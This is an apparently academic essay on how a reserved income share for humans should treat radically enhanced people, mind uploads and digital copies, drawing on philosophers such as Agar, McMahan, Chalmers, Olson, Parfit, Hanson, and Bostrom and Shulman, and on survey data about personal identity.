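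Agar also thinks it unsurprising that nobody can describe the higher level, because anyone who really understood the reasoning that makes a post-person could do some of it, and would therefore be a post-person. As evidence that the level exists, he argues that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, so it would be odd if the vast range of possible minds above the human level contained no further step. He acknowledges that three cases are not many. Rocks also have no minds, so only the step from sheep to persons is from one kind of mind to another.

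In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) imagines *supra-persons*, whose mental capacities exceed those of humans by more than human capacities exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about 1,000 others from being wrongfully killed. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons would justify killing an ordinary person, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. He suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same abilities would not raise anyone's status, but thinks enhancement might produce new abilities, such as directly experiencing another person's mental states. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing.

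McMahan's figures concern killing and need not apply to income. If a pool gave one supra-person double weight, she would receive 3,960 units and each of the other 99 members would receive 1,980, a loss of 1%. Under Agar's version, her needs come first, so the others could lose any amount. The size of the difference in status therefore matters more to the other members than whether it exists.

Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, concludes that if there is a maximum moral status and post-persons have it, ordinary people must drop to partial status. But Terrill assumes that post-persons exist and defines them as having higher status than ordinary people, which is what Buchanan disputes.

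Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that moral status should depend on vulnerability, so enhancement could lower it. Gray expects brain technology to let enhanced people control their own moods and pain. On a sinking ship, Gray argues, ordinary passengers should board the lifeboats first, because the enhanced ones can switch off their terror and the pain of the cold. This view could support a smaller share for enhanced members, but feeling less doesn't make a person safer. The enhanced passengers still couldn't survive for long in the water. People with mutations that stop them from feeling pain often injure themselves without noticing, and it would be absurd to cut their share.

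Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but not that creating them must be wrong. He argues that the comparison with monkeys is unfair because humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anybody. If morality requires post-persons to compensate those they harm, ordinary people might end up no worse off. A reserved human share would be an obvious way to provide that compensation. Douglas adds that people who become post-persons may benefit from the change, provided they remain the same individuals. Members therefore have an interest in being free to enhance themselves, and a rule that expels them for it would harm that interest.

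Even if higher moral status exists, it would make a poor membership test. If Agar is right that ordinary people cannot state what makes someone a post-person, the officials running the share could not state it either. Buchanan's main worry, as Gray describes it, gives a simpler reason for protecting the unenhanced. Enhanced people might build an economy in which ordinary people have nothing useful to do, much as bridge players may reasonably leave out people who can only manage Go Fish. That could happen even if everyone had the same moral status.

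### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Suppose the woman with the failing neurons replaces 1% of them each month with devices that do exactly what the old neurons did. The process takes eight years and four months, and because the devices work the same way, she thinks and feels the same throughout.

| Artificial neurons | Units a year she needs | Could somebody copy her mind from the devices? |
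|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | No |
| 1% | 1,000 | No |
| 50% | 1,000 | About half of it, if the devices are readable |
| 99% | 1,000 | Nearly all of it, if they are readable |
| 100%, in her own body | 1,000 | Yes, if they are readable |
| 100%, without a body | 1 | Yes, if they are readable |

At 1% she resembles a stroke patient with an implant, and hardly anyone would want to expel her. If 1% is harmless, another 1% seems harmless too, and the same reasoning continues to 100%. Arguments of this form are unreliable, because pulling out one hair never makes a man bald, yet some men are bald. The series shows only that no particular percentage marks the change, not that she is still human at the end. By the principle of substrate non-discrimination, she has the same moral status at 100% as at 0%, so a legislature that wants to expel her needs some other reason.

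A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and with a limit of 50%, a single neuron would make the difference between 2,000 units a year and nothing. McMahan raises the same difficulty about absolute moral prohibitions. However carefully torture is defined, some act just outside the definition will be almost as bad as one just inside it, so it is arbitrary to allow the first in an emergency and forbid the second whatever the stakes.

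This line would differ from other arbitrary legal lines, such as the voting age of eighteen, that legislators could cite in its defense. Nobody can put off turning eighteen, and people who are too young to vote only have to wait. The woman can choose whether to cross the line, and if she did, she would lose her share for life.

The percentage of neurons replaced is also the wrong thing to measure. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mostly coordinates movement, and only about 19% are in the cerebral cortex, which does most of what people call thinking. A member who replaced her whole cerebellum would fail a 50% test even with her cortex untouched, while one who replaced her whole cortex would pass. The percentage also doesn't show whether the devices are readable or whether the member still has a body to feed, which are the facts that matter for the pool.

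A sharp limit would also change behaviour. A patient at 49% whose disease is getting worse would have to weigh the next operation against 80,000 units of income over forty years, and some would refuse it and lose their memory. Others would have the operation secretly and avoid honest doctors. Since a neural device is invisible from outside, officials would need regular brain scans to catch them.

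### Three rules and someone who never chose

A man whose parents altered him as an embryo would be a good test of any rule that makes enhancement a reason for ending membership, because he agreed to none of the changes. He needs only 600 units a year to live, and his brain grew around devices that a machine can read.

The simplest rule sets no upper limit on enhancement for anyone born human. Under this rule he stays a member, provided "born human" means having human parents. The rule costs the other members little, because enhancement alone adds nobody to the class. If ten of the 100 members no longer needed the money, expelling them would raise everyone else's share only from 2,000 units to 2,222. The rule also fits Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that everyone's minimum should include the option of posthuman development, which would be a strange offer if people lost their share by accepting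 it. In the long run, however, most members might be enhanced people who don't need protection, and they might control the fund. The equal division would then need legal protection that a majority vote couldn't remove.

A second rule ends membership at a functional threshold, such as the ability to be copied. This comes closer to the real danger than a percentage does, but it would expel people for an ability they may never use. Someone whose parents chose the enhancement would be excluded from birth because of their decision. If the aim is to deter parents, it would be fairer to charge them. A worse flaw is that uploading would work by scanning an ordinary brain, so once it became possible, every unenhanced human could be copied too, and nobody would qualify for membership. A legislature could fix this by ending membership only when someone actually makes a copy, but the rule would then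 be about copying rather than enhancement.

The remaining option is a tapered share, which shrinks gradually as a member changes. If the payment fell in proportion to artificial neurons, each percentage point would reduce it by 20 units a year, and nobody would lose the whole share at once. But at 75% the woman would receive 500 units while her body still needed 1,000. Tapering by living costs makes more sense. The share could fall by half of whatever a member saves by needing less than 1,000 units. The man saves 400, so his share would fall to 1,800. After living costs he would have 1,200 left, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary member, so his enhancement would still leave him financially better off. A man whose needs were naturally that low would get the same payment. This taper applies the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which concerns moral status, to income.

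McMahan's work gives a reason to doubt that his parents' gift was enough to justify denying him a share. McMahan argues that a fetus has only a weak interest in cognitive enhancement, because it has so little psychological connection with the adult it will become. The main reason to provide the enhancement is that a better life gets lived, whoever lives it. McMahan is discussing fetuses that would otherwise have severe cognitive limitations, but the connection between fetus and adult is just as weak in this case. In any event, the man still has to obtain 600 units a year.

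The taper's drawback is that officials must keep measuring everybody's living costs, and members would have a reason to exaggerate them. Lying could gain a member at most about 500 units a year, compared with 2,000 under a cut-off. But the taper would save little at first. If ten members came to need only 1 unit each, it would free 4,995 units, or about 55 for each of the other 90, which might not cover the cost of the inspectors. If 90 members changed that much, it would free nearly 45,000 units and raise the other ten members' payments from 2,000 to about 6,500. A legislature could reasonably start with no upper limit and add a taper only when a large part of the class had changed.

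## Does a person who uploads keep the share?

Uploading could do in one procedure what took eight years for the woman with the failing neurons. Suppose Dave, one of the 100 members, uploads. The upload remembers Dave's childhood and expects his next payment of 2,000 units, but it needs only 1 unit a year to run, while Dave needed 1,000 to live. Whether officials should pay the upload depends partly on what happened to Dave's body.

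### Three kinds of uploading

Many people expect *destructive uploading* to arrive first. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes one possible method, in which technicians freeze the brain, examine it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the results into a computer model. This process destroys the brain, so only the upload can claim the person's share.

In *non-destructive uploading*, a scanner records Dave's brain without harming it, so there are now two claimants. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. He thinks it natural to hold that BioDave keeps the rights to Dave's possessions, and that DigiDave has some rights but not those. There is also a practical reason for the fund to favor BioDave, who still needs food. Chalmers knew of no scanner expected soon that could record a brain this way without harming it.

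The remaining kind is *uploading after death*, either from a brain in cold storage or from records of the person's life. By then the fund has closed Dave's account. Chalmers considers leaving money in a bank at compound interest to pay later generations for the work, but doubts that today's financial system will still be relevant. A share that resumed when its owner was uploaded might be a better incentive. But whoever controlled the upload could collect 2,000 units a year at a cost of 1, and would have little reason to care how good the records were.

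### Is the upload still Dave?

An upload might not be conscious. Some philosophers think that only biological systems can be. If they are right, the fund would be paying a machine that feels nothing. Chalmers thinks consciousness more likely depends on how a system is organised, whatever its parts are made of. He points out that although nobody knows how a computer could produce consciousness, nobody knows how neurons do either.

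Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the one who uploaded. If Dave had a perfect duplicate, the two would have the same kinds of experience, but Dave would still die if someone killed him and spared the duplicate. So for an upload to be Dave, something besides similarity must connect it to him.

On psychological theories, the connection is that the later person's memories, intentions and character derive from Dave's in the right way. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has the best-known modern discussion. If a scan is an acceptable way to pass on these traits, Dave survives destructive uploading. Bostrom and Shulman, who think a person can survive this way, compare it to regaining consciousness after a coma. The comparison shows that an interruption need not matter, since no fund would expel a member for spending six months unconscious. But a coma patient wakes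 up with the same brain, so the comparison doesn't show that a person can survive losing their brain.

In *To be human is to be animal*, the philosopher Eric Olson defends *animalism*, the view that people are biological organisms. An organism cannot be sent as information, so on this view Dave dies in the laboratory and the upload is a new individual with his memories.

Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, also argues that psychological theories have trouble with duplicates. A technician who can load Dave's scan into one computer can load it into two. The two uploads can't both be Dave, because he was one person, and neither has a better claim than the other. Parfit and others respond that psychological continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. But a non-destructive scan also creates a branch, so neither the biological man nor the upload would be Dave, and a physically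 harmless scan would have ended his existence. Olson adds that if Martians were scanning his brain now, he might cease to exist in mid-sentence without anyone noticing. A fund that adopted this theory would have to expel a healthy man because he had been scanned, and anyone could end another person's membership by secretly copying her.

A *closest-continuer* theory avoids this. Dave survives as whoever is most closely related to him afterwards, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. This fits what most people would probably say about the two cases, but it makes DigiDave's identity, and his income, depend on whether BioDave is still alive in another building.

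Olson's other example raises a problem for uploading after death. Two societies have the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The British society wants only a replica to question, because it thinks Wittgenstein has suffered enough, while the Austrian society wants the man himself back as a tourist attraction. Olson can find nothing that the two would do differently. Officials therefore couldn't tell by examining an upload whether it was the dead member or a replica.

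Chalmers leans towards thinking that destructive uploading preserves a person, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it. Brenner (2024) doubts that copying mental states could move someone into a computer, whichever account of what persons are is correct.

A legislature can decide whether an upload keeps the share without first settling whether the upload is the same person. Heirs receive property without being the person who died, and an Alaskan who moves to Ohio loses the oil dividend while remaining the same person. Parfit concluded that identity matters less than people think, and that they should care instead about psychological continuity, whether or not it branches. Olson (2022) asks in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* whether uploading might serve people's interests just as well even if it could not move them to a computer. If it would, Dave has a good reason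 to want his upload to receive the share even if the upload is someone else.

### What people think

In a 2020 survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), about 1,000 philosophers considered whether a person survives having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, and 27.5% towards survival. Yet psychological theories of identity, which make survival easier to accept, were more popular than biological ones, by 44% to 19%. Doubts about machine consciousness may partly explain this. When asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the whole body from new matter, 35% chose survival and 40% death.

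Much of the evidence about what the public thinks comes from stories about brain transplants. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine that surgeons swap the brains of two crash victims, one of whom owes money or faces a punishment. In an experiment with 300 Americans, 257 thought that somebody still had to pay. Of these, half took all the money from the bank account assigned to the debtor's old body, and 21% took all of it from the other account. The result is hard to interpret, since someone who believes that the debtor woke up in the other body might still choose her old account because it belongs to her.

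Another experiment, with 1,500 adults chosen to resemble the U.S. population, included a clearer question about which combination of brain and body should go to prison. Among those who understood the swap, 41% gave the whole prison sentence to the convicted man's mind in its new body and 11% gave it to his old body. The question most like one about a share was about who should get the use of a car. Only 25% gave it entirely to the mind and 13% entirely to the body, so most people gave neither answer.

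Protzko and colleagues then compared 679 members of the public with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. When asked where the man was after the operation, 40% of the professionals and 32% of the public said he was with his old body. The researchers suggest that professionals may prefer the body because it is easier to identify when someone has to enforce a debt. The people who ran a reserved human share would probably have similar jobs and worries.

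*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports an experiment with 733 usable participants and concludes that most people think it takes very little for a person to count as surviving. But it also describes earlier work by Nichols and Bruno in which people rated, on a scale from 0 to 9, whether a patient survived a brain transfer. The average was 5.95 when the patient's psychology was preserved and 4.09 when it was not. Neither average shows a strong conviction.

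All of these transplants preserve a living brain, so they are weaker evidence about uploads. The *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* used stories about a scientist who uploads and loses his body. Participants did not see this as dying or as suicide, and those with more anxiety about death were more likely to approve. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* found that favourable attitudes have increased over the last few years, and that more people would now upload if their body was dying. However, people who approve of uploading may not want uploads to receive part of the reserved share.

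### One income, two thousand years

The argument for letting Dave's upload keep the share is that the same person should have the same entitlement. Nobody loses a pension by having a heart transplant. If Dave has a fatal illness, a rule that ended his share when he uploaded would punish him for choosing the only treatment that might save him. Uploading might also be a deeply personal choice, and a state that took away people's income for making it would put heavy pressure on how they live. The argument is good if the share belongs to Dave as an individual, but much weaker if he receives it because his body is vulnerable and expensive to maintain.

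The opposing argument starts from the upload's ability to spend nearly all of the money on running faster. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans, and they cite Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling the speed would at first cost only about twice as much. If a year of experience costs the upload 1 unit, 2,000 units buy 2,000 years of experience in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine that the energy needed to support one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio, the payment would still buy 240 years.

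Payments have to follow the calendar, because if the fund paid 2,000 units for each year of experience, an upload running at 100 times human speed could claim the entire pool of 200,000 units in one year. To an upload running 2,000 times faster than a human, a yearly payment would seem to arrive once every 2,000 years, and it might complain that everyone else is paid far more often. An upload could also copy itself, and its share might then have to be divided among the copies.

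### What an upload would live on without a share

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploads, which he calls *ems*. Most are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and they earn little more than they cost to run. Biological humans can't compete for jobs, so they live on investments such as stocks and real estate. They own most of the capital at first, and although their fraction shrinks, the economy grows so fast that even modest holdings could make them rich. People who have no assets, insurance or charity to rely on may starve.

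In such an economy, an average person who uploaded without a share would probably earn very little, because employers could hire a copy of someone better. But Dave's spare 1,000 units from one year could keep him running at human speed for a thousand years if prices stayed the same. Losing the share would therefore be much less dangerous for him than for a biological member, as long as he could keep his property when he uploaded. A law that classes uploads as software, as Tennessee's appears to, might give his savings to his heirs.

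Hanson expects human property to be fairly safe because ems would rely on the same laws and financial institutions to deal with each other, and robbing humans would risk damaging those institutions. That is plausible for a while, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and expropriations kept happening at their historical rate on digital timescales, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so an 80-year human life would span 80,000 years of em experience, many times longer than any legal system has survived. Uploads who still drew shares could help defend the pool, since they would have a reason to protect it and would be fast enough to keep up with other digital minds.

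### Four possible rules

| Rule | Destructive upload | Non-destructive upload | Upload after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Upload draws the share for as long as it runs | BioDave draws the share, then DigiDave after BioDave's death | Payments resume |
| Forfeit | Share ends | Share ends, though BioDave still needs 1,000 units | No share |
| Life interest tied to the body | Share ends | BioDave draws the share until he dies | No share |
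| Keep on a promise not to copy | Upload draws the share while it keeps the promise | BioDave draws the share, and DigiDave, already a copy, gets nothing | Payments resume if the upload promises |

Letting uploads keep the share would give members a financial reason to upload. A biological member has 1,000 units left after living costs, but an upload running at human speed has 1,999. If the biological original survived the upload, the fund would also have to let the upload take over the share when the original died. Otherwise, anyone offered both destructive and nondestructive uploading would have a reason to choose the one that destroys the brain. But then any member could use a scan as insurance against death, and shares would stop returning to the pool.

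This can become a problem even if nobody makes copies. Suppose 1.25 babies are born each year and join with full shares, and everyone uploads at 80 instead of dying. After 80 years, the 100 biological members share the pool with 100 uploads, and each receives 1,000 units, just enough for a body. After another 80 years, there are 200 uploads and each member receives 667 units.

If people upload when they are young, the biological members eventually die out instead. Suppose half of each generation uploads before having children and the other half has just enough children to replace itself. Successive generations then number 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the uploads eventually total about 100. Each share would still be around 2,000 units, but uploads would hold nearly all the shares.

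**Forfeit.** A rule that ended membership on uploading would keep most healthy people in their bodies. A 40-year-old with 40 years left would give up 80,000 units and save 39,960 in living costs, a net loss of 40,040. People with large private fortunes could ignore this loss, so the rule would mainly restrain those who depend on the fund. If half the members uploaded, the other 50 would each receive 4,000 units a year, which would make staying more attractive but would also give members a reason to persuade each other to upload. The rule would be indefensible for non-destructive uploading, because BioDave would still need food but would have no income.

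**A life interest that ends with the body.** A *life-interest share* returns to the pool when its holder dies, and the holder can't sell it or leave it to anyone. If it ends when the body dies, officials need only a death certificate and don't have to decide whether the upload is conscious or whether it is Dave. Members would have no financial reason to give up their bodies early, but could make a non-destructive upload at any age if they paid its costs themselves. Many would probably wait until the end of their lives to upload, so this rule would do the most to maintain the number of biological humans without penalising BioDave.

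Ending the share when the body dies treats someone who chooses destructive uploading at 40 as if he had died, which seems harsh if he is now in a robot body and claiming his share. A gentler version would pay the upload for as long as the body would probably have lasted. A patient with a year to live would get one more year of payments, and a healthy 40-year-old would get 40 years. Uploads would no longer accumulate without limit, since each would eventually leave the pool. But the healthy 40-year-old would again gain by uploading, because his living costs would disappear while the payments continued.

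A person who uploads could keep the share on the condition that they promise not to copy themselves. Members who wanted many copies could refuse and leave the pool. The promise would have to distinguish between running a second mind and storing a file, because an upload without a backup could die in a power failure, and moving to a new computer may involve briefly having two files. The sensible limit is one running mind, with any number of inactive backups. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would also have to keep the promise through 10,000 years of experience every ten calendar years.

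The promise alone would affect the decision to upload and the number of biological humans in much the same way as the unconditional right to keep the share, because uploads would still have more spare income and never die. The fund could remove the income advantage by paying everyone's basic living costs first and dividing the remainder equally, with an upload's costs fixed at those of running at human speed. Dave would then have the same amount to spend before and after uploading, apart from a gain of about 10 units that every member would share. With 100 uploads and 100 biological members, each upload would receive about 500 units and each biological member about 1,500. If the number of uploads kept growing by 1.25 a year and none made copies, the pool could cover every member's living costs for about 80,000 years.

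## What happens to the share of a person who makes copies?

If a person can upload and keep the share, the fund must also decide what that person's copies receive. For example, a larger pool than before might have 1,000 equal members who share 2,000,000 units a year, so each again gets 2,000. One member, Nadia, is an upload who needs 1 unit a year to run. She makes 99 copies of herself, so 100 Nadias now remember joining the fund. Together they are a *copy group*, meaning an original person and all of that person's copies.

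| Rule | Nadia's group gets | Fraction of the pool | Each Nadia gets | Each other member gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full share for each copy | About 182,000 | 9.1% | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Splitting | 2,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 2,000 |
| Original only | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 for the original, nothing for the copies | 2,000 |
| Forfeiture by the whole group | 0 | 0% | 0 | 2,002 |

### Why full shares fail

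If each copy gets a full share, Nadia's 99 copies bring in about 180,000 units a year and cost 99 to run. After ten doublings, 1,024 Nadias would hold just over half of the pool, and everybody else would get 989 units each, less than a biological body needs. Other members would have to copy themselves to protect their shares. If all 1,000 members made 99 copies each, each member and their copies would together hold 0.1% of the pool again, and the members would be spending 99,000 units a year on copies that hadn't raised anyone's income.

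Even short-lived copies could collect shares. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a "fission-fusion monster", an AI that can divide and merge at will. It is one entity on October 31 and splits into a million on November 1, each of which applies for unemployment benefits and receives a cookie. They all vote on November 2, then merge on November 3 into one entity that owns a million cookies. If a million Nadias existed on payment day, they would collect 1,998,000 of the pool's 2,000,000 units.

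Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, treats this as a general problem for individual rights, which require stable, countable persons. In an excerpt on his blog, he considers making new copies wait before they can vote, perhaps for seven years, as immigrants typically do before applying for citizenship. He also considers allowing only one division a year. Neither limit would protect the pool for long. If each member of Nadia's group divided once a year, the group would still reach 1,024 in ten years. Even with a seven-year wait for each copy's first payment, all 1,024 would be receiving payments by year seventeen.

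### The same problem with votes

Philosophers have thought more about how copying affects votes than about how it affects money. Bostrom and colleagues argue that if digital minds gain the vote on equal terms, a democracy will have to deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds that function and feel exactly as humans do, restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote, or accept that voting power will go to whoever is able and willing to pay for copies. The last option would waste money and marginalise people who can't afford copies or don't want to buy influence.

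A reserved share faces the same choice, but letting people compete by making copies would be even worse for money than for votes. Poor people couldn't make many copies that only vote, because each one costs money. But a copy with a full share brings in well over a thousand times its running cost, so even the poorest upload could make one and use its income to pay for more.

Restrictions on copying would protect the pool only if they held everywhere. The remaining option is unequal shares. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) provides some support for this option. It argues that an AI could in principle be a person in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense, with a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think such an AI should simply receive human rights and responsibilities. Artificial persons would differ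 from humans in their forms of personal identity, the conditions for their continued existence and their motives for cooperating, which makes identical treatment hard to justify.

### How splitting works

Bostrom and colleagues describe one system of unequal votes in a footnote. A society would give votes to an initial population, such as today's voters and their existing children once they come of age. Whenever one of these people created a new eligible being, the two would split the creator's voting rights, so the voting power of each "clan" would stay constant. The rule would cover copies, other digital minds that people create as surrogates, and biological children. Shulman and Bostrom's idea of making people share their vote with their duplicates is a narrower version of this rule.

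The idea also appears in *Ideas wanted*, a thread on the forum LessWrong about democracy among uploads. One commenter points out that if copies start with their maker's opinions, splitting the maker's vote among them means the balance of votes changes only when somebody changes their mind.

A *splitting rule* for money gives each new copy part of its maker's share, so the group's total stays the same. Nadia's 99 copies then add nothing to the group's income from the fund and cost 99 units to run. She might still want them for company or for the wages they could earn, but she would no longer make them to collect shares. Another commenter in the thread fears that unrestricted copying would fill the solar system with copies of a man from Alaska "who just really likes himself". Under a splitting rule, he might still want copies, but he and they would together get only 2,000 units a year from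 the fund.

Splitting the share also means that the fund doesn't have to count minds, because it pays the group 2,000 units whether there are two Nadias or two thousand. This is a big advantage because it isn't clear how anyone would count them. When Caviola and Saad designed their survey, they struggled to find a suitable criterion for telling one digital mind from another. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the same one. Merging causes no trouble either, because if Nadia merged with another member, the resulting mind would hold both shares and nobody else's income would change.

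How the group divides its total matters. Suppose one of Nadia's copies makes 900 more. If all 1,000 Nadias split the 2,000 units equally, each gets 2. The 99 who had no part in the decision lose 18 units each, so dilution recurs inside the group. Under the rule in the footnote, creators split only their own rights, so the copy that made 900 more would share its 20 units with them, leaving about 0.02 each, and the other 99 Nadias would keep 20 each.

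If 100 copies each have a hundredth of a vote and all agree, their votes add up to one whole vote for the same candidate, so they lose nothing. But a hundredth of an income may be too little to survive on, as someone in the LessWrong thread pointed out. Still, unequal incomes are easier to defend in principle than unequal votes. Bostrom and colleagues classify their own splitting rule as a way of denying equal votes, which is a serious thing for a democracy to do. By contrast, few people think it is an insult to three sisters that they must divide an estate an only child would have inherited whole.

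### Weighting by speed

Robin Hanson has suggested giving more voting power to digital minds that run on faster computers. Bostrom and colleagues think this might reduce vote inflation, because nobody could multiply their votes by running lots of slow, cheap copies. But it would also give more influence to minds that could afford fast hardware or had jobs that required it.

That drawback would defeat the purpose of a reserved share. Since an upload's running cost rises roughly in line with its speed, Nadia could use 100 units of hardware to run 100 minds at human speed, 10,000 at a hundredth of human speed, or only herself at a hundred times human speed. Under speed weighting, each choice would earn her 9.1% of the pool, so she could take as much from the other members as before without making any copies.

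*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers measuring computation instead of counting individuals, which avoids deciding where one mind ends and another begins. That may suit a population estimate, but a fund that paid out on that basis would again give the money to whoever owned the most hardware.

Speed would be more useful for dividing a fixed share within a group of copies. Schwitzgebel asks whether a copy that runs at a hundredth of human speed would deserve a hundredth of the votes and public resources. A hundredth is about right for running costs, because that is what the slow copy needs, and dividing the share this way wouldn't affect anyone outside the group.

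### One claim or a hundred?

Splitting the share assumes that the 100 Nadias have only one member's claim between them. Philosophers who study similar cases call the division of one person into several *fission*. Derek Parfit called whatever connection matters in survival the *R-relation*. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan 2015) explains that this relation need not be one-to-one. Every Nadia could therefore be R-related to the woman who joined the fund, and each would then have an equally good claim to inherit her share. That is a reason to divide the share among them instead of giving it all to one, but it doesn't entitle them to 99 more shares.

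Briggs and Nolan show that another view of fission could lead to much larger claims. On this view, which they call *Multiple Occupancy*, everyone who exists after a division was already there before it, sharing one body. They imagine six people about to share a pie. One slice would give each of them 32 units of enjoyment, and a whole pie would give one person 63. Then one of them announces that they will be divided into a hundred people next week. If the other five give up their slices, they lose 160 units between them, but the hundred people already sharing that one body gain 31 each, for a total of 3,100. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being, counted person by person, should therefore hand over the whole pie.

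By the same reasoning, Nadia could demand 100 shares as soon as she had booked the procedure. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended Multiple Occupancy, would block that claim by counting people who completely overlap at a given time as one person at that time. Briggs and Nolan reply that a theory about making the world better can't be limited to a single moment. But a fund that pays yearly can count people one moment at a time, so it could use Lewis's method on each payment day. This would block only claims made in advance, because once the copies are running, Lewis would count 100 people, and the fund would need the splitting rule.

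A fund reserved for people alive on its founding date would also have trouble with copies, because each Nadia remembers being alive then. Thornley makes a related point about *person-affecting views*, which hold that the moral importance of people's welfare depends on when, or whether, they exist. On these views, our obligations can depend on how we answer questions about personal identity.

*Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* (Otsuka 2017) gives some support to the original-only rule by arguing that people can rationally anticipate the experiences of someone who results from their own fission, but not those of a replica. If Nadia carries on undisturbed while a machine makes 99 replicas, she can reasonably regard the share as still hers. But there may be no undisturbed original, for example if a technician transfers Nadia's file to new hardware and starts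 it 100 times. The Nadias couldn't tell which of them was the original by comparing memories, and it isn't clear that any of them would be the original.

Officials could choose one Nadia at random to receive all 2,000 units, giving each a 1% chance. Each would get 20 units on average, the same as under splitting, but hardly anyone would prefer the lottery. A Brazilian court faced a similar problem in a paternity case described in *How to Count AIs* (2026). A DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

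### Penalty or accounting?

As a matter of accounting, a copy might receive less than a full share because 100 minds are drawing on one member's money. This reduction doesn't depend on fault, so it applies whether the copying was legal, illegal or accidental. A copy might also lose money as a penalty, but only if somebody broke a rule. Taking the whole group's share makes sense only as a penalty, because if Nadia and her copies split her share, they take no more from the pool than she did alone.

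Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. The obvious objection is that the copies did nothing wrong, since they didn't exist when their maker broke the law. A commenter in the LessWrong thread adds that denying rights to illegal copies would amount to slavery. If a fund divided the maker's share between the maker and the copies, it would remove the financial incentive for copying without treating the copies as criminals.

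The objection is weaker when a copy remembers planning the crime. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people are responsible for what they did earlier in their lives, and that related instances of an AI might share responsibilities in a similar way. A Nadia who remembers deciding to make 99 illegal copies can't easily claim to be innocent. But if a court fined Nadia 2,000 units and every copy inherited the whole fine, her group would owe 200,000. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, it is plausible that the total punishment deserved cannot increase merely because a person divides, though this idea conflicts with some popular beliefs about punishment. The court could avoid the increase by splitting the fine the same way as the share, at 20 units each.

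Penalties also work only if they fall on someone who cares. *How to Count AIs* describes identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her assets before a court can seize them. A group of Nadias might do the same, with one copy taking the blame and losing 20 units while the other 99 carried on.

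Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions on self-sacrificing groups may have to target the group's goals or its creators. *How to Count AIs* proposes placing related copies in a single legal entity, called an A-corp, so that the law could govern them whether or not they cared about one another. Splitting one share among the copies also works whether or not they care about one another, because the group's total stays the same.

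One forum commenter proposed a harsher deterrent, which would transfer the maker's property and rights to the illegal copy. Another replied that before copying, an upload has no reason to care more about one of the resulting minds than the other. If so, the threat wouldn't deter anyone.

### Stolen, temporary and edited copies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most uploads to fear mind-theft, which could lead to torture, slavery and exposed secrets. Suppose a thief steals Nadia's file and runs 99 copies. If each copy gets a full share, the thief can probably take the money. Under forfeiture, Nadia loses her income because someone committed a crime against her, and any enemy could expel her this way. The original-only rule protects Nadia if she can prove she is the original, but leaves the stolen copies with nothing. Splitting one share equally among all 100 would reduce her income from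 2,000 units to 20.

It would be fairer to charge the copies to whoever made them. A thief who was a member would have to split his own share with the copies, and an employer who pressured Nadia into copying herself would have to pay for their upkeep. If nobody could catch the thief, the fund could cover the copies' running costs, at about a tenth of a unit per member. Paying only the running costs would also leave little profit for anyone who faked the theft of their own mind.

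Temporary copies cause a different problem. Schwitzgebel describes an idea of Hanson's in which people make a thousand copies of themselves to think through a decision, such as whom to marry, and the copies vanish once they have an answer. If every copy took a permanent fraction of the share, Nadia would lose almost all her income by making one decision this way. The fund could instead pay copies by the day and return a deleted copy's fraction to the rest of its group.

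The survivors would then gain from deletions. In a group of 100, one deletion raises each survivor's income by only 0.2 units a year. But if there are only two Nadias, either can raise her income from 1,000 units to 2,000 by deleting the other. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that killing one of five nearly identical copies ten minutes after they separate seems less of a tragedy than killing someone unique. If the law punished such killings lightly for that reason, it would do little to counter the financial motive. Sending the deleted copy's fraction to the general pool would greatly weaken that motive, since Nadia would share the gain with every other member. But it would penalise groups that lost a copy by accident.

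Nadia might also edit a copy until it no longer met the legal definition of a copy. If children received full shares and copies didn't, she would want it to count as a child. Bostrom and colleagues foresee digital minds doing something similar with votes, by creating surrogates that share their political preferences and meet the eligibility requirements. Even if the fund gave nothing to other kinds of new minds, Nadia might edit the copy to avoid sharing her income with it.

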